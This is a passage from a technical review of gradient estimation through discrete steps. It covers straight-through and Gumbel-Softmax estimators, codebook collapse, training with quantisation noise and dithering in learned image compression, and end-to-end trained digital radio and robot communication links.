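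*Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) shows that the copied gradient differs from the gradient of a network without quantisation by at most a constant times the distance between $z$ and its code. The constant depends on how sharply the slope of the loss changes. In the first example, the slope at $z$ is (1.2, −0.6), which differs from the copied slope by 1.26, twice the distance of 0.63. The bound does not cover the effect of switching to another code.

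The rotation trick treats the code as a rotated and rescaled version of $z$, and in the backward pass it applies the reverse rotation to the gradient instead of copying it unchanged. In the first example, A lies 37 degrees clockwise from $z$, so the gradient turns 37 degrees anticlockwise and becomes (2.36, −0.48). An output of (0.8, −0.6), which also maps to A, would get (0.20, −2.40). Plain copying gives both outputs the same gradient, regardless of their positions relative to the code. The rotated gradient is still an approximation, and in the second example it also switches $z$ to the worse code within two updates.

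### Why codes die

Each update to the codebook moves only the code vectors the encoder just chose. As the encoder's weights change, its outputs drift, and the chosen codes follow them. A code that isn't chosen stays where it is, ends up farther from the outputs, and becomes even less likely to be chosen. Huh and colleagues observed this process, called codebook collapse, in an image classifier where more than 95% of the codes fell out of use.

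Collapse and the estimator's gradient error make each other worse. With fewer codes in use, an output is on average farther from its nearest code, so the copied gradient is less accurate and the encoder's updates are more erratic. The gradient error spikes during the collapse but can fall to zero afterwards, because the encoder learns to output the few codes still in use exactly. A low error late in training can therefore be misleading.

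Huh and colleagues compared existing remedies on a photo classifier with 1,024 codes and 100 classes. They initialized the codebook from either k-means clusters of the encoder's outputs or random vectors.

| Remedy | Codes in use, k-means start | Accuracy | Codes in use, random start | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 67.0% | 6.8% | 59.3% |
| Choose codes at random, favouring near ones | 87.8% | 67.3% | 16.3% | 60.8% |
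| Recompute the codebook by clustering every epoch | 99.2% | 63.7% | 99.0% | 62.7% |
| Replace codes unused for 20 updates | 99.8% | 69.3% | 99.9% | 68.6% |

With a randomly initialized codebook and no remedy for unused codes, about 70 codes stayed in use, so a message that could carry 10 bits carried at most about 6. Replacing each unused code with a randomly chosen encoder output raised accuracy by 9 points. Reclustering kept as many codes in use but gave lower accuracy, because the decoder had to adapt to a new codebook every time.

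### Remedies that update the whole codebook

Replacing unused codes doesn't fix the reason they go unused, as Huh and colleagues point out. Their method gives all the codes a shared shift and scale, so an update from one chosen code moves every other code too. SimVQ goes further and multiplies the whole codebook by a learned matrix. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026) tested SimVQ on vehicles that share what their sensors detect over a limited link. With an ordinary codebook of 1,024 vectors, only four were still receiving significant updates by epoch 11, which leaves about 2 of the 10 bits that each code index could carry. SimVQ kept the codebook in wide use.

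*NSVQ* (2026) addresses the drift itself. It replaces dead codes and adjusts the codebook loss while the encoder is still changing, then freezes the encoder. *Beyond Stationarity* (2026) also addresses drift, with two methods, one of which uses a transformer to let codes influence each other's updates.

Finite scalar quantisation has no learned codebook. The encoder outputs a few numbers, and the system squashes each into a fixed range and rounds it to one of a few levels, using a straight-through gradient for the rounding. Four numbers with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels give 1,000 codes. The method is essentially the rounding in *Emergent Quantized Communication* applied to a very short vector. Because the grid is fixed, codes can't lag behind the encoder's outputs during training, although the encoder can still leave some codes unused. In the vehicle study, SimVQ gave a better trade-off between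 accuracy and bandwidth than finite scalar quantisation.

The share of codes in use can also fail to reveal a collapse. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) gives a case where the encoder uses every code but chooses one nearly all the time. Perplexity, which measures the effective number of codes, is 1.02 in that case and 10 when the encoder uses the codes equally. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) argues that the distance between outputs and codes is the more basic quantity, because minimising it forces the encoder to use the whole codebook, but full use does not make the distance small.

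### Codebooks with Gumbel noise

A sender can also score every code and pick one with Gumbel-Softmax, with no nearest-vector search. *GeoMotionGPT* does this with 512 codes for human movement, using a hard choice in the forward pass. Its researchers also trained a version without the straight-through step, in which the decoder got soft blends:

| Measure | Soft blends | Hard choice, straight-through |
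|---|---|---|
| Final reconstruction loss on validation data | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Unused codes, out of 512 | 323 | 0 |
| Uses of the most common code | 50,482 | 6,300 |

The soft version's loss first fell to 0.30, lower than the straight-through version's final loss, then rose. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between soft training and hard use. The training schedule may have contributed, because it lowered the temperature from 0.4 to 0.01, where soft gradients are very noisy.

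An ordinary VQ-VAE with the same number of codes reached a lower reconstruction loss, 0.24, than the Gumbel version. It also used all 512 codes, though less evenly. The researchers accepted the higher loss because the Gumbel version let them train the codes to be nearly at right angles to each other, which they wanted for the language model that reads the tokens. These are single runs, so small differences mean little.

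Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, chose Gumbel-Softmax over VQ-VAE because they expected more stable training. Their sender sees examples of a task and writes a short program in learned symbols, and their receiver executes it one symbol at a time. After training on sequence shifts of one to five places, the system used symbol 231 for a shift of one and 476 for a shift of two, and it wrote a shift of eight as four 231s and two 476s. It solved 99% of the unseen shifts of six to ten places when a gradient search refined each program, and none without the search.

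Macfarlane and colleagues search over soft programs and also run the final program in its soft form, to avoid a gap between optimisation and use. This is possible only because the two networks share a computer rather than communicating over a digital link. With Gumbel-Softmax, lowering the temperature too quickly severely reduced performance.

### Agents that learn a shared codebook

Emergent-language researchers have also used codebooks. In the matched comparison above, Carmeli and colleagues' codebook agents did best on single concepts, with accuracy of at least 99.9% on the objects, shapes and digits. When trained on combinations from scratch, they reached only 27% on the five-attribute objects, far below Gumbel-Softmax and rounding. When they trained on single concepts first, they reached 100% on these objects, and their score on coloured shapes rose from 21% to 99%.

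The gain depended on the task. Results improved by only two points on photographs and got slightly worse on QR codes, whose patterns do not split into visible concepts. Concept training did not help Gumbel-Softmax overall, though it raised accuracy in the digit game from 36% to 80%. The method needs data sorted by concept and a message length that matches the number of concepts, so the agents had a lot of help in finding the structure.

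*VQEL* does not use labelled concepts. Each sender first plays the game alone. It writes a message from its codebook, reads it back and tries to identify the object. This stage uses straight-through gradients throughout. The sender then plays with a receiver that gets only the symbols, and REINFORCE adjusts the sender. All the methods in the next table send four symbols from an alphabet of ten, which gives 10,000 possible messages, the same as the number of objects in the first game. The receiver picks from 100 candidates.

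| Game | Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | REINFORCE | Codebook, solo play first | Codebook, no solo play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 78% | 51% | 86% | 28% |
| Coloured shapes, unseen combinations | 82% | 86% | 91% | 88% |
| Simple black-and-white shapes | 81% | 88% | 93% | 88% |
| Faces | 90% | 93% | 91% | 87% |

With equal capacity, the codebook method beat Gumbel-Softmax in every game, but on faces the margin was only one point and REINFORCE beat both. Most of the learning happened during solo play. In the object game, a sender frozen after that stage reached 85%, and further training with the receiver added one point.

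The codebook alone was not enough, as the 28% for objects shows. Without solo play, the sender has to learn its codebook and the meaning of its symbols at once from the noisy REINFORCE signal. Solo play did not improve Gumbel-Softmax senders, so the benefit seems to come from combining it with the codebook. Solo play also gives the sender a gradient through its own messages without connecting it to another agent's network, so the two agents stay separate in the sense Lazaridou and Baroni asked for.

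## Image compression: noise in training, rounding in use

Rounding after training did little harm to Carmeli and colleagues' vectors of 100 numbers, but their training loss did not penalize message length. In an image codec, the sender turns a photograph into numbers and rounds them, and the receiver rebuilds the photograph. The training loss includes the number of bits sent. Switching from soft to rounded values can therefore change both file size and picture quality.

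### Bits plus weighted distortion

Zhang, Li and Liu (2023), in *On Uniform Scalar Quantization for Learned Image Compression*, describe the usual design. An encoder network turns an image $x$ into an array of real numbers $y$, which are rounded to integers $\hat y$. Another network, the entropy model, assigns a probability $q$ to each possible integer at each position. A lossless coder then writes the integers to a file using about $-\log_2 q$ bits for each, so more probable integers take fewer bits. The decoder network reads the integers back and produces the image $\hat x$.

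All three networks train on one loss, which *Wavefront Parallelization for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) still gives as the standard objective:

$$\mathcal L=\underbrace{\sum_i-\log_2 q(\hat y_i)}_{\text{bits}}+\lambda\,\underbrace{d(x,\hat x)}_{\text{distortion}}.$$

The distortion $d$ is usually the mean squared error between the two images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the bit rate. For example, the baseline in *Multi-Sample Training for Neural Image Compression* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) was a widely used codec. It took 0.527 bits per pixel and had a squared error of 32.6 and a loss of 1.017, which implies a $\lambda$ of about 0.015. An uncompressed colour photograph takes 24 bits per pixel.

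So the channel has no fixed capacity. The networks learn how much to send, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between file size and quality. Researchers train one model for each of several values of $\lambda$, then compare methods by their curves of file size against quality. They usually summarise the comparison with the BD-rate, the average change in file size at equal quality.

### Which networks can learn from rounded values

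Rounding blocks the gradient only to the encoder, just as any hard message blocks it only to the sender. The decoder and the entropy model work on the rounded values, so they can train on them with exact gradients.

The score-function estimator would give the encoder an unbiased gradient. But its variance is excessive because an image code has so many values, as Zhang and Liu (2025) explain in *The Gap Between Principle and Practice of Lossy Image Coding*. Codec researchers instead train with one of several substitutes for rounding.

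In *End-to-End Optimized Image Compression*, Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli (2016) added uniform random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to each value during training. Rounding errors lie in the same range, so the noise imitates them, and the gradient passes through the addition unchanged. Straight-through rounding instead uses the rounded values in the forward pass and treats rounding as the identity in the backward pass.

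David Minnen and Saurabh Singh combined noise and rounding in training in 2020. In their mixed method, the entropy model estimates the number of bits from noisy values, while the decoder gets rounded values with a straight-through gradient.

Soft-to-hard annealing replaces rounding with a smooth staircase function that steepens during training. In a common version, a parameter $\alpha$ sets the steepness, and an input of 0.3 becomes 0.29 at $\alpha=1$, 0.16 at $\alpha=4$ and 0.002 at $\alpha=16$. As in the four-object example, the staircase alone doesn't limit how much information gets through, because it never maps two inputs to the same output and a good enough decoder can undo it. *Universally Quantized Neural Compression* (Agustsson and Theis, 2020) therefore adds uniform noise after the soft rounding, then applies a matching smooth function that removes much of the noise.

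Soft-then-hard training relies on the fact that only the encoder needs a stand-in for rounding. In *Soft then Hard*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) first train the whole model with added noise, then freeze the encoder and retrain the decoder and the entropy model on rounded values.

| Method | Decoder's input in training | Input to the bit estimate | Error in the encoder's gradient | Train-test gap |
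|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Noisy | Noisy | No bias for the noisy loss | In bits and distortion |
| Straight-through rounding | Rounded | Rounded | Biased | None |
| Mixed | Rounded | Noisy | Biased for the distortion | In bits only |
| Annealed soft rounding with noise | Soft-rounded and noisy | Soft-rounded and noisy | No bias for the soft loss, but variance grows with sharpness | Shrinks as sharpness rises |
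| Soft-then-hard | Noisy, then rounded | Noisy, then rounded | No bias for the noisy loss; encoder frozen in the second stage | None after the second stage |

### The gap in a single value

A worked example shows how far the bit estimate can be from the actual number of bits. In most recent codecs, the entropy model predicts the mean and scale (standard deviation) of a bell curve for each value. The probability of an integer is the area under the curve within half a unit of that integer.

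Suppose the predicted mean is 0, the predicted scale is 0.11, and the encoder outputs exactly 0. Rounding gives 0, which has a probability of 0.999995 and takes 0.000008 bits to encode. In training, noise shifts the same output to a value between −0.5 and 0.5. A noise draw of 0.4 takes 0.29 bits, a draw of 0.5 takes a full bit, and the average over all draws is 0.15 bits. If a 768 × 512 photograph has 200,000 such values, the training loss includes about 30,000 bits for them, or 0.08 per pixel, but the finished file uses fewer than two bits for all of them.

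| Encoder's output | Predicted mean and scale | Average bits in training, with noise | Bits in use, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.000008 |
| 0.1 | 0 and 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.000008 |
| 0.1 | 0 and 0.01 | 2.8 | Practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.11 | 0.15 | 1 |

In the third row, the entropy model is very confident. Noise moves the value beyond 0.5 in a tenth of draws, and the model gives those results such a low probability that they take up to 77 bits to encode, which makes the training loss too high. In the last row, the training loss is too low. The encoder's output lies midway between two integers, and the model has to split its probability evenly between them, so encoding the rounded value takes a full bit that the training loss doesn't include.

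Zhang and colleagues recommend two remedies that match these rows. The first is a lower bound on the predicted scale during training. A bound of 0.11 changes the case in the third row to the one in the second. It adds almost no bits in use, because a rounded 0 already takes almost none at that scale. In a codec trained with noise, raising the bound from 0.000001 to 0.11 changed files from 11.3% larger than those of BPG, a conventional image format, to 0.5% smaller.

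The second remedy subtracts the predicted mean before rounding and adds it back afterwards, so that the last row takes as many bits as the first. With the mixed method and a tiny bound, this made files 3.2% smaller than BPG's instead of 7.2% larger. With the bound at 0.11, it saved only another 0.4 percentage points, so the two remedies partly overlap.

### The trade-off between the gap and the gradient error

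Removing the train-test gap during training usually makes the encoder's gradient worse. Zhang and colleagues measured the gradient of the bit estimate at a predicted scale of 0.3. Its variance was 11.9 with plain noise and 29,351 with soft rounding at a sharpness of 10. The variance fell to 75 when they treated only the last step, the function that removes the noise, as the identity in the backward pass, but this introduced an average error of 2.1.

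For the bits, there is a way out. Agustsson and Theis point out that the derivative of an average over uniform noise is a difference between two endpoints:

$$\frac{d}{dy}\,\mathbb E_u\big[h(y+u)\big]=h(y+0.5)-h(y-0.5).$$

If $h$ is the number of bits needed to encode one value, the exact gradient takes two evaluations of $h$ and no random draws. This shortcut doesn't work for the distortion, which depends on all the values together through the decoder, so its gradient still requires a choice between bias and variance. At a maximum sharpness of 4, the biased and unbiased gradients both saved about 6.2% over BPG. At 12, the biased gradient saved 9.1% and the unbiased one only 3.9%.

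Bias also harms some networks more than others. Zhang and colleagues compressed single random numbers, which let them calculate the exact gradient. Straight-through rounding did well with a linear encoder, where it beat a randomised version of rounding that had a train-test gap, but it did extremely badly with a non-linear one. In small networks that compressed handwritten digits, the largest bias they found grew roughly with the size of the encoder and the decoder.

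They then added attention blocks, which let a network relate distant parts of an image, to a full codec at a low bit rate. Adding them to the decoder of a noise-trained codec lowered the training loss by 1.9% but raised the real loss, measured with rounding, by 3.0%. The stronger decoder was better at decoding noisy values but worse at decoding rounded ones. With the mixed method, whose decoder trains on rounded values, adding attention to the decoder lowered both losses. Adding attention to the encoder instead lowered the training loss by 0.4% with noise and raised it by 1.8% with the mixed method, which fits the view that a biased gradient harms a stronger encoder more.

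The same researchers compared the methods on published codec designs. The table shows file size savings relative to BPG, averaged over two sets of test photographs, before and after retraining the decoder and entropy model on rounded values. The soft-rounding results use the unbiased gradient for the distortion.

| Codec | Added noise | Mixed | Annealed soft rounding with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
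| Hyperprior with context model (2018) | 6.6% → 13.0% | 12.7% → 13.9% | 16.3% → 17.2% |
| Channel-wise context model (2020) | 3.5% → 18.0% | 18.8% → 19.2% | 17.6% → 19.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues (2020), no attention | 17.6% → 30.2% | 27.1% → 28.5% | 30.5% → 31.9% |
| Cheng and colleagues (2020), with attention | 28.9% → 32.2% | 19.6% → 26.4% | 31.9% → 33.0% |
| ELIC (2022) | 12.1% → 30.1% | 31.2% → 31.7% | 25.2% → 32.5% |

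Before retraining, the noise-trained codecs were often far behind, and they had the largest train-test gap in four of the five designs. Retraining removed the gap for every method, so the remaining differences come from what each encoder learned. The noise-trained codecs recovered most of their deficit, and their encoders were competitive. On both versions of Cheng and colleagues' codec, the noise-trained encoder ended up ahead of the mixed one.

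Soft rounding with noise came first in every row after retraining, by 0.3 to 3.3 points. Part of that lead may come from tuning, since Zhang and colleagues chose the method's maximum sharpness for each design based on performance after retraining, and the noise and mixed methods had no such setting. They used a single random seed throughout. Training with the biased gradient failed to converge for some versions of both Cheng codecs. The best balance between gap and gradient error therefore has to be found separately for each network.

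### Why noise trains a better encoder

Guo and colleagues argue that the noise, besides imitating rounding, makes training a form of variational autoencoder, in which random disturbance forces the encoder to spread different images apart. Straight-through and annealed training lose this effect as the values become deterministic, and their gradients are biased or unstable. In a small test with handwritten digits and a very short code, the noise-trained encoder covered the code space more fully, and its decoder drew the wrong digit less often. The evidence from this test is mostly pictures of the learned codes, but the results from full codecs are consistent with it. Straight-through training was unstable in both codec designs tested and gave clearly larger files at low bit rates.

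Their retraining stage and a learned rounding step for each value together cut file sizes by 8.9% on Cheng and colleagues' codec, with most of the gain coming from the retraining. The encoder has to stay frozen during retraining, because otherwise this second stage would be straight-through training, with the problems that the first stage was meant to avoid.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The older methods are still in use. *Lossy Neural Compression for Geospatial Analytics* (2025), a review, reports that the mixed method, with rounding for the distortion and noise for the bits, seems to work best in practice. Zhang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Generalized Gaussian Model for Learned Image Compression*, note that this method leaves a train-test gap in the bits and that attempts to close it with straight-through rounding have performed poorly. They keep the noise and adjust the lower bound on the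 scale to the shape of the predicted distribution. *A Theoretical Framework for Rate-Distortion Limits in Learned Image Compression* (2026) still describes added uniform noise as the way to make the whole system trainable. *Noise-Regularized Training for Learned Image Compression* (2026) also keeps the uniform noise, and adds Gaussian noise to the input image that is reduced to zero during training.

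Researchers who use hard rounding tend to introduce it late. *LANCE* (2026) fits a small codec to each image, using soft rounding with noise for most of the optimisation and straight-through rounding for the last iterations. Early use can make training fail. *A Projection-Based Surrogate Gradient Interpretation for Neural Codec Wrappers* (2026) found that straight-through rounding made training diverge at low bit rates in a system with neural networks before and after a conventional codec, and used a different approximate gradient instead.

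Zhang and Liu tried to measure how much compression is lost to rounding and the training problems it causes. Their best working codec made files 24% smaller than those of VTM, the reference software for the H.266 video standard. They estimated that a similar system would make files 35% smaller than VTM's if it could send values with Gaussian noise and use only as many bits as the information they carried. Closing that gap would shrink the codec's files by about another 14%. Rounding and its training problems probably account for much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it, because the two systems also send different kinds of message. For one family of codecs, the difference grew as the networks became larger, so more powerful networks do not automatically remove it.

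### Dithering: the same noise in training and use

Kapoor and colleagues' agents keep their noise after training, so that nothing has to change, and a codec can do the same. The sender and receiver first generate the same random offset $U$, uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, from a shared random seed. The sender transmits the integer $K=\operatorname{round}(y-U)$, and the receiver adds the offset back:

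$$K+U=y+\big[\operatorname{round}(y-U)-(y-U)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the rounding error of $y-U$. Because $U$ is uniform over an interval of length one, $y-U$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between two integers, so the error is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 for any value of $y$. For example, if $y$ is 2.3 and $U$ is 0.4, the sender rounds 1.9 to 2, and the receiver adds 0.4 to get 2.4. If $U$ is −0.3, the sender rounds 2.6 to 3, and the receiver gets 2.7.

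Training can therefore add uniform noise without creating a train-test gap. Engineers call this dithered or universal quantisation, and *Algorithms for the Communication of Samples* (2021) traces it to the 1960s, when Roberts applied it to grey-scale pictures.

If the coder also knows the offset, the average length of $K$ equals the information that the receiver gains about $y$, so the extra randomness does not waste bits in that sense. Each value needs its own independent offset in training. If all values shared one noise draw, the encoder could keep one value at zero, and the decoder could read the noise from it and subtract it from the others.

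The score-function estimator is usually unbiased, but Xu and colleagues point out that it wrongly gives a gradient of zero here. The noisy value has a constant density between $y-0.5$ and $y+0.5$, so its log-probability has zero slope inside that interval, and changing $y$ only moves the two ends. Reparameterisation missed the gradient in the same way in the one-bit example, where all of the gradient came from jumps.

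### Robots on unreliable links

*Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise* (Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues, 2020) applies dithering to robots that communicate over a digital link. Two simulated robots move on a 10 × 10 grid. In the first task, each sees its own position and its partner's goal but not its own goal, so it depends on its partner's messages. A message is ten numbers, each rounded to one of 16 levels, which makes 40 bits per step. The robots using dithering learned nearly as fast as robots that exchanged unrounded numbers, and much faster than robots that learned 40-bit messages by reinforcement learning.

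Real links also corrupt bits, and the robots' designers may not know how. If the chance of an error depends on the message, it depends on the sender's output in an unknown way, so the derivative is again unknown. Freed and colleagues solved this by having the sender and receiver agree on a random reordering of the 16 levels before each transmission. The sender transmits the reordered symbol and the receiver reverses the reordering, so a corrupted symbol becomes one of the other 15 at random, whatever the original message. The researchers also represented each number as an angle, so that an error can wrap around smoothly from the highest level to the lowest.

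The gradient is unbiased again, but the noise remains. In tests on the first task, the link flipped 10% of the zeros and 5% of the ones. With scrambling, about 27% of the ten four-bit numbers in each message would arrive wrong. The reinforcement-learning robots failed completely. The others still learned the task, but more slowly and with a worse final result than on a perfect link.

Scrambling probably has its own drawback. A flipped last bit that would otherwise only change level 6 to level 7 can produce any level after scrambling.

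In the harder second task, each robot had to find its goal and could see either goal only from close by. On a perfect link, dithered messages worked better than no communication but worse than unrounded messages, possibly because 16 levels were too coarse. With a much lower error rate, about 6% of numbers, learning was unstable for both dithering and reinforcement learning. An exact gradient did not make this task learnable, but the researchers suggest more tuning might.

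They also varied the message size in the first task, where naming one of the 100 goals takes $\log_2 100\approx6.6$ bits. Messages of ten numbers, each rounded to one of four levels, did about as well as unrounded messages. Ten-bit and even five-bit messages did only slightly worse, but two-bit messages did far worse.

### When plain rounding beats the system with no gap

Agustsson and Theis trained image codecs with noise and compared two ways of using them on the Kodak set of 24 test photographs. One kept the noise through dithering, so it had no train-test gap, and the other switched to ordinary rounding, as most codecs do. Rounding gave the better trade-off between file size and squared error, both for a simple linear codec and for a deep one with a hyperprior. Zhang and Liu report that later work found the same.

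The worked example shows how this can happen. A dithered codec uses as many bits as the training loss counts, so a value that the encoder sets to 0 takes 0.15 bits instead of almost none. The decoder also receives a noisier number. For an output of 0.1, rounding produces a squared error of 0.01, while dithering produces 0.083 on average unless the decoder learns to ignore the noise. In such cases, switching from noise in training to rounding in use improves the results, and dithering closes the gap by removing that improvement.

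Agustsson and Theis got better results by annealing soft rounding in the dithered channel. If the encoder ends by rounding and the decoder starts by rounding, the offset disappears, because $\operatorname{round}(\operatorname{round}(y)+U)=\operatorname{round}(y)$. Smooth versions of these two steps can therefore be sharpened toward hard rounding while the noise stays the same in training and use. With the linear codec, this beat the usual method of training with noise and rounding in use, but with the deep codec it did so only at low bit rates.

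They concluded that a better match between training and use helps simple models most, whereas Guo and colleagues found that the mismatch hurts complex models most. The two experiments probably measured different things. A linear decoder cannot learn to remove noise, so it benefits greatly from a built-in denoising step. A deep decoder can learn to remove noise, but it then becomes specialised in noisy values, as in Zhang and colleagues' attention experiment, and gains more from retraining on rounded values.

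Picture quality also depends on more than squared error. In the linear codec, rounding left visible blocks in the pictures, and dithering hid nearly all of them but added some grain. A viewer might prefer the dithered picture even though its squared error is higher.

For a codec judged by file size and squared error, closing the train-test gap is worthwhile only if it improves the rounded result. Straight-through rounding and dithering both avoid the gap, but straight-through rounding often trains a poor encoder, and dithering adds noise that the finished codec doesn't need. Training the encoder with noise and then retraining the other networks on rounded values closes the gap without either problem, although the encoder itself is never trained with rounding.

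## Digital radio links trained end to end

A compressed image file usually reaches its decoder intact, but a radio signal picks up noise on the way. To send a picture by radio, engineers traditionally compress it into bits, add redundant bits so that the receiver can correct errors, and turn the result into radio signals. A link trained end to end replaces these steps with two networks, a transmitter (the sender) and a receiver, which train together to reduce the receiver's error at a task such as rebuilding the picture or naming what it contains.

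Fewer bit errors don't always mean better task performance. *Not All Symbols Are Equal* (2026) describes a link that places its less important symbols close together, where noise easily mixes them up, and its important ones far apart. On clear channels it made more bit errors than a standard link, but its task quality was about 15% higher on average.

### Two hard choices, then noise

A radio sends numbers in pairs, and each pair is a point in a plane. Digital equipment allows only a fixed set of points, called a constellation. In 16-QAM, for example, the points form a 4 × 4 grid and each one carries 4 bits. A digital link can therefore discretize in two steps, first rounding the picture's features to bits or to the nearest codeword, then mapping the bits or the codeword's index to constellation points. Some designs combine the steps by rounding the transmitter's output directly to the nearest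 constellation point.

The noise acts on the hard symbol. If the transmitter sends the point $x$, the receiver gets

$$y=hx+n,$$

where $n$ is random noise and $h$ describes how the path weakens and rotates the signal. Neither depends on the networks' weights, so the derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ is simply $h$. A gradient can pass back through a known channel of this kind, and only the hard choice before it causes trouble.

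The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the signal divided by that of the noise, and is usually given in decibels. The two powers are equal at 0 dB, and the signal is ten times as strong at 10 dB. Shannon's formula gives the most bits that each use of the channel can carry, $\log_2(1+\text{SNR})$, which is 0.3 bits at −6 dB, 3.5 at 10 dB and 6.0 at 18 dB. A constellation of four points carries at most 2 bits, so it falls well short of Shannon's limit when the SNR is high but loses little when it is low. An analogue link can send any point in the plane, so it isn't capped by the number of points, and researchers use it as the benchmark for digital links.

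### Moving each output to the nearest signal point

*DeepJSCC-Q* (Tung, Kurka and colleagues, 2022) adapts an analogue image link to fixed constellations. The forward pass sends the constellation point nearest to each encoder output. The backward pass differentiates an average of all the points, weighted by a softmax of their negative squared distances from the output. A hardness parameter rises from 5 to 100 during training, which concentrates the average on the nearest point.

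The effect of a given hardness depends on how far apart the constellation points are. In a standard grid of 4,096 points with average power 1, neighbouring points are about 0.04 apart. At a hardness of 100 the blend still averages over several of them, so its derivative is almost exactly 1 and the method becomes the plain straight-through estimator. With four points, which are 1.41 apart, the derivative at the same hardness reaches 100 on the boundary between two points and falls below 0.01 once the output is 0.04 from the boundary. Most outputs would give the transmitter almost no gradient, as with Gumbel-Softmax at a low temperature.

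Tung and colleagues trained separate models at 7, 10 and 16 dB and tested them over a range of SNRs on the 24 Kodak photographs. Image quality rose steadily with the number of constellation points, and with 4,096 points it nearly matched the analogue link. The 4,096-point models also clearly beat a conventional system that combined the BPG image format with error-correcting codes at 7 and 10 dB, but the models with 16 or 64 points did not. Letting the points move during training helped the smaller constellations but slightly hurt the largest, perhaps because the largest one's settings needed more tuning.

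The learned links also degraded gradually as the channel got worse, whereas a conventional link fails abruptly once errors exceed what its code can correct.

In *Distribution-Aware Constellation Learning for Image Transmission*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train their system in two stages. The constellation points start in rings, because the outputs of an image encoder cluster around zero. The first stage trains on soft blends of the points and adjusts their positions, while the temperature falls from 0.25 to 0.05. The second stage fixes the points and trains the networks on hard symbols with the straight-through gradient.

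With the same number of epochs, training only on hard symbols converged poorly. The researchers attribute this to large jumps early in training, when many outputs are far from any constellation point. Training only on soft blends worked better but still lost some quality in use. The full method had lower squared error at 10 dB than the other digital systems and came close to the analogue ones.

### Choosing signal points with Gumbel-Softmax

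In *Joint Coding-Modulation for Digital Semantic Communications via Variational Autoencoder* (Bo, Duan and colleagues, 2023), the transmitter outputs a probability for each point in the signal constellation, which serves as the vocabulary, and sends a point drawn at random from those probabilities. Training uses straight-through Gumbel-Softmax at temperature 1.5. The network chooses the two coordinates of each point independently, so 64-QAM needs 16 probabilities instead of 64.

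The receiver both rebuilds and classifies small CIFAR-10 photographs. The link sends each photograph, which consists of 3,072 numbers, as 128 signal points. Bo and colleagues tested SNRs from −18 to 18 dB. Classification accuracy was nearly the same for every method, and the methods differed mainly in the quality of the rebuilt photographs. The usual measure of picture quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is also in decibels. When PSNR rises by 10 dB, the squared error falls to one tenth of its previous value.

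| Constellation | Most bits per point | PSNR below the analogue link at 18 dB | Squared error relative to the analogue link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-QAM | 2 | 4.8 dB | About 3.0 times |
| 16-QAM | 4 | 2.8 dB | About 1.9 times |
| 64-QAM | 6 | 1.4 dB | About 1.4 times |

At −6 dB and below, the digital links performed about as well as the analogue one. This fits Shannon's limit, because such a noisy channel can't carry even the 2 bits that four points offer. The earlier one-bit system in *Learning Based Joint Coding-Modulation for Digital Semantic Communication Systems* (2022) beat its analogue counterpart at low SNR. An analogue transmitter could in principle send the same two points, so training must have failed to find a good solution for the analogue network.

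Bo and colleagues also compared their method with DeepJSCC-Q. At 18 dB, their method was ahead by 0.3 dB with 16-QAM on CIFAR-10, and by 0.66 dB with 16-QAM and 0.15 dB with 64-QAM on a larger set of images. They attribute the gain to choosing points at random, which they say avoids the information lost in a hard decision. That explanation is doubtful for the finished link because, for any fixed receiver, the expected loss is an average over the messages the transmitter might draw, so always sending the best one is at least as good as drawing at random. The randomness more likely helped during training, by making the transmitter try different points.

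In *From Analog to Digital*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a single image link that supports several constellation sizes and trained it with a differentiable approximation of the whole step from signal point to received symbol.

### Training over an unknown channel

All of these methods need a formula for the channel. Real channels include amplifiers, converters and other hardware that is hard to model. Ait Aoudia and Hoydis avoid the formula with a score-function estimator, which they introduced in *End-to-End Learning of Communications Systems Without a Channel Model* (2018) and developed in *Model-free Training of End-to-end Communication Systems* (2018).

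The transmitter turns one of 256 messages into four signal points, which it can place anywhere as long as the average power stays fixed. Training alternates between the two networks, with ten steps for each in turn. The receiver trains by ordinary backpropagation on the signals that arrive, and its gradient needs no channel formula. When the transmitter trains, it adds a small random perturbation $w$ to each number it sends. The receiver reports its loss $\ell$ for each message over a separate feedback link. If the perturbation has standard deviation $s$, the gradient estimate for that number is, apart from a constant close to 1,

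$$\hat g=\ell\,\frac{w}{s^2}.$$

Backpropagation then carries the estimate into the transmitter's own weights, whose derivatives are known.

The choice of $s$ trades bias against variance. The estimate is correct for the perturbed signals but biased for the clean ones sent in use. Ait Aoudia and Hoydis proved that this bias vanishes as $s$ shrinks if the channel is smooth. There is no such proof for channels that contain rounding, although the estimator still runs on them. A smaller $s$ also makes the estimate noisier. If the loss is about 1 whatever the perturbation, the standard deviation of the estimate is $1/s$, which is 6.7 at the value Ait Aoudia and Hoydis used, 0.15, and 20 at 0.05. The receiver always trains on clean signals, so the perturbation creates no train-test gap for it.

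They trained at 10 dB on a channel with plain noise and at 20 dB on a fading channel, where $h$ changes at random. On both channels, the error rate matched that of a link trained by backpropagation through the exact channel formula. The first paper found that the score-function method learned faster than backpropagation on the fading channel, but the second found it slower on both channels, mainly in the first 150 iterations. Noise in the reported losses did no harm as long as the feedback link's SNR was above 6 dB.

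The second paper also trained a link over real hardware, with one radio board acting as both transmitter and receiver. After a few minutes of training, the link beat standard 4-QAM both over a cable and through the air. It also beat a nearly optimal set of signals designed by numerical search, but through the air this happened only when a known extra symbol was first used to correct for the path's effect on the signal.

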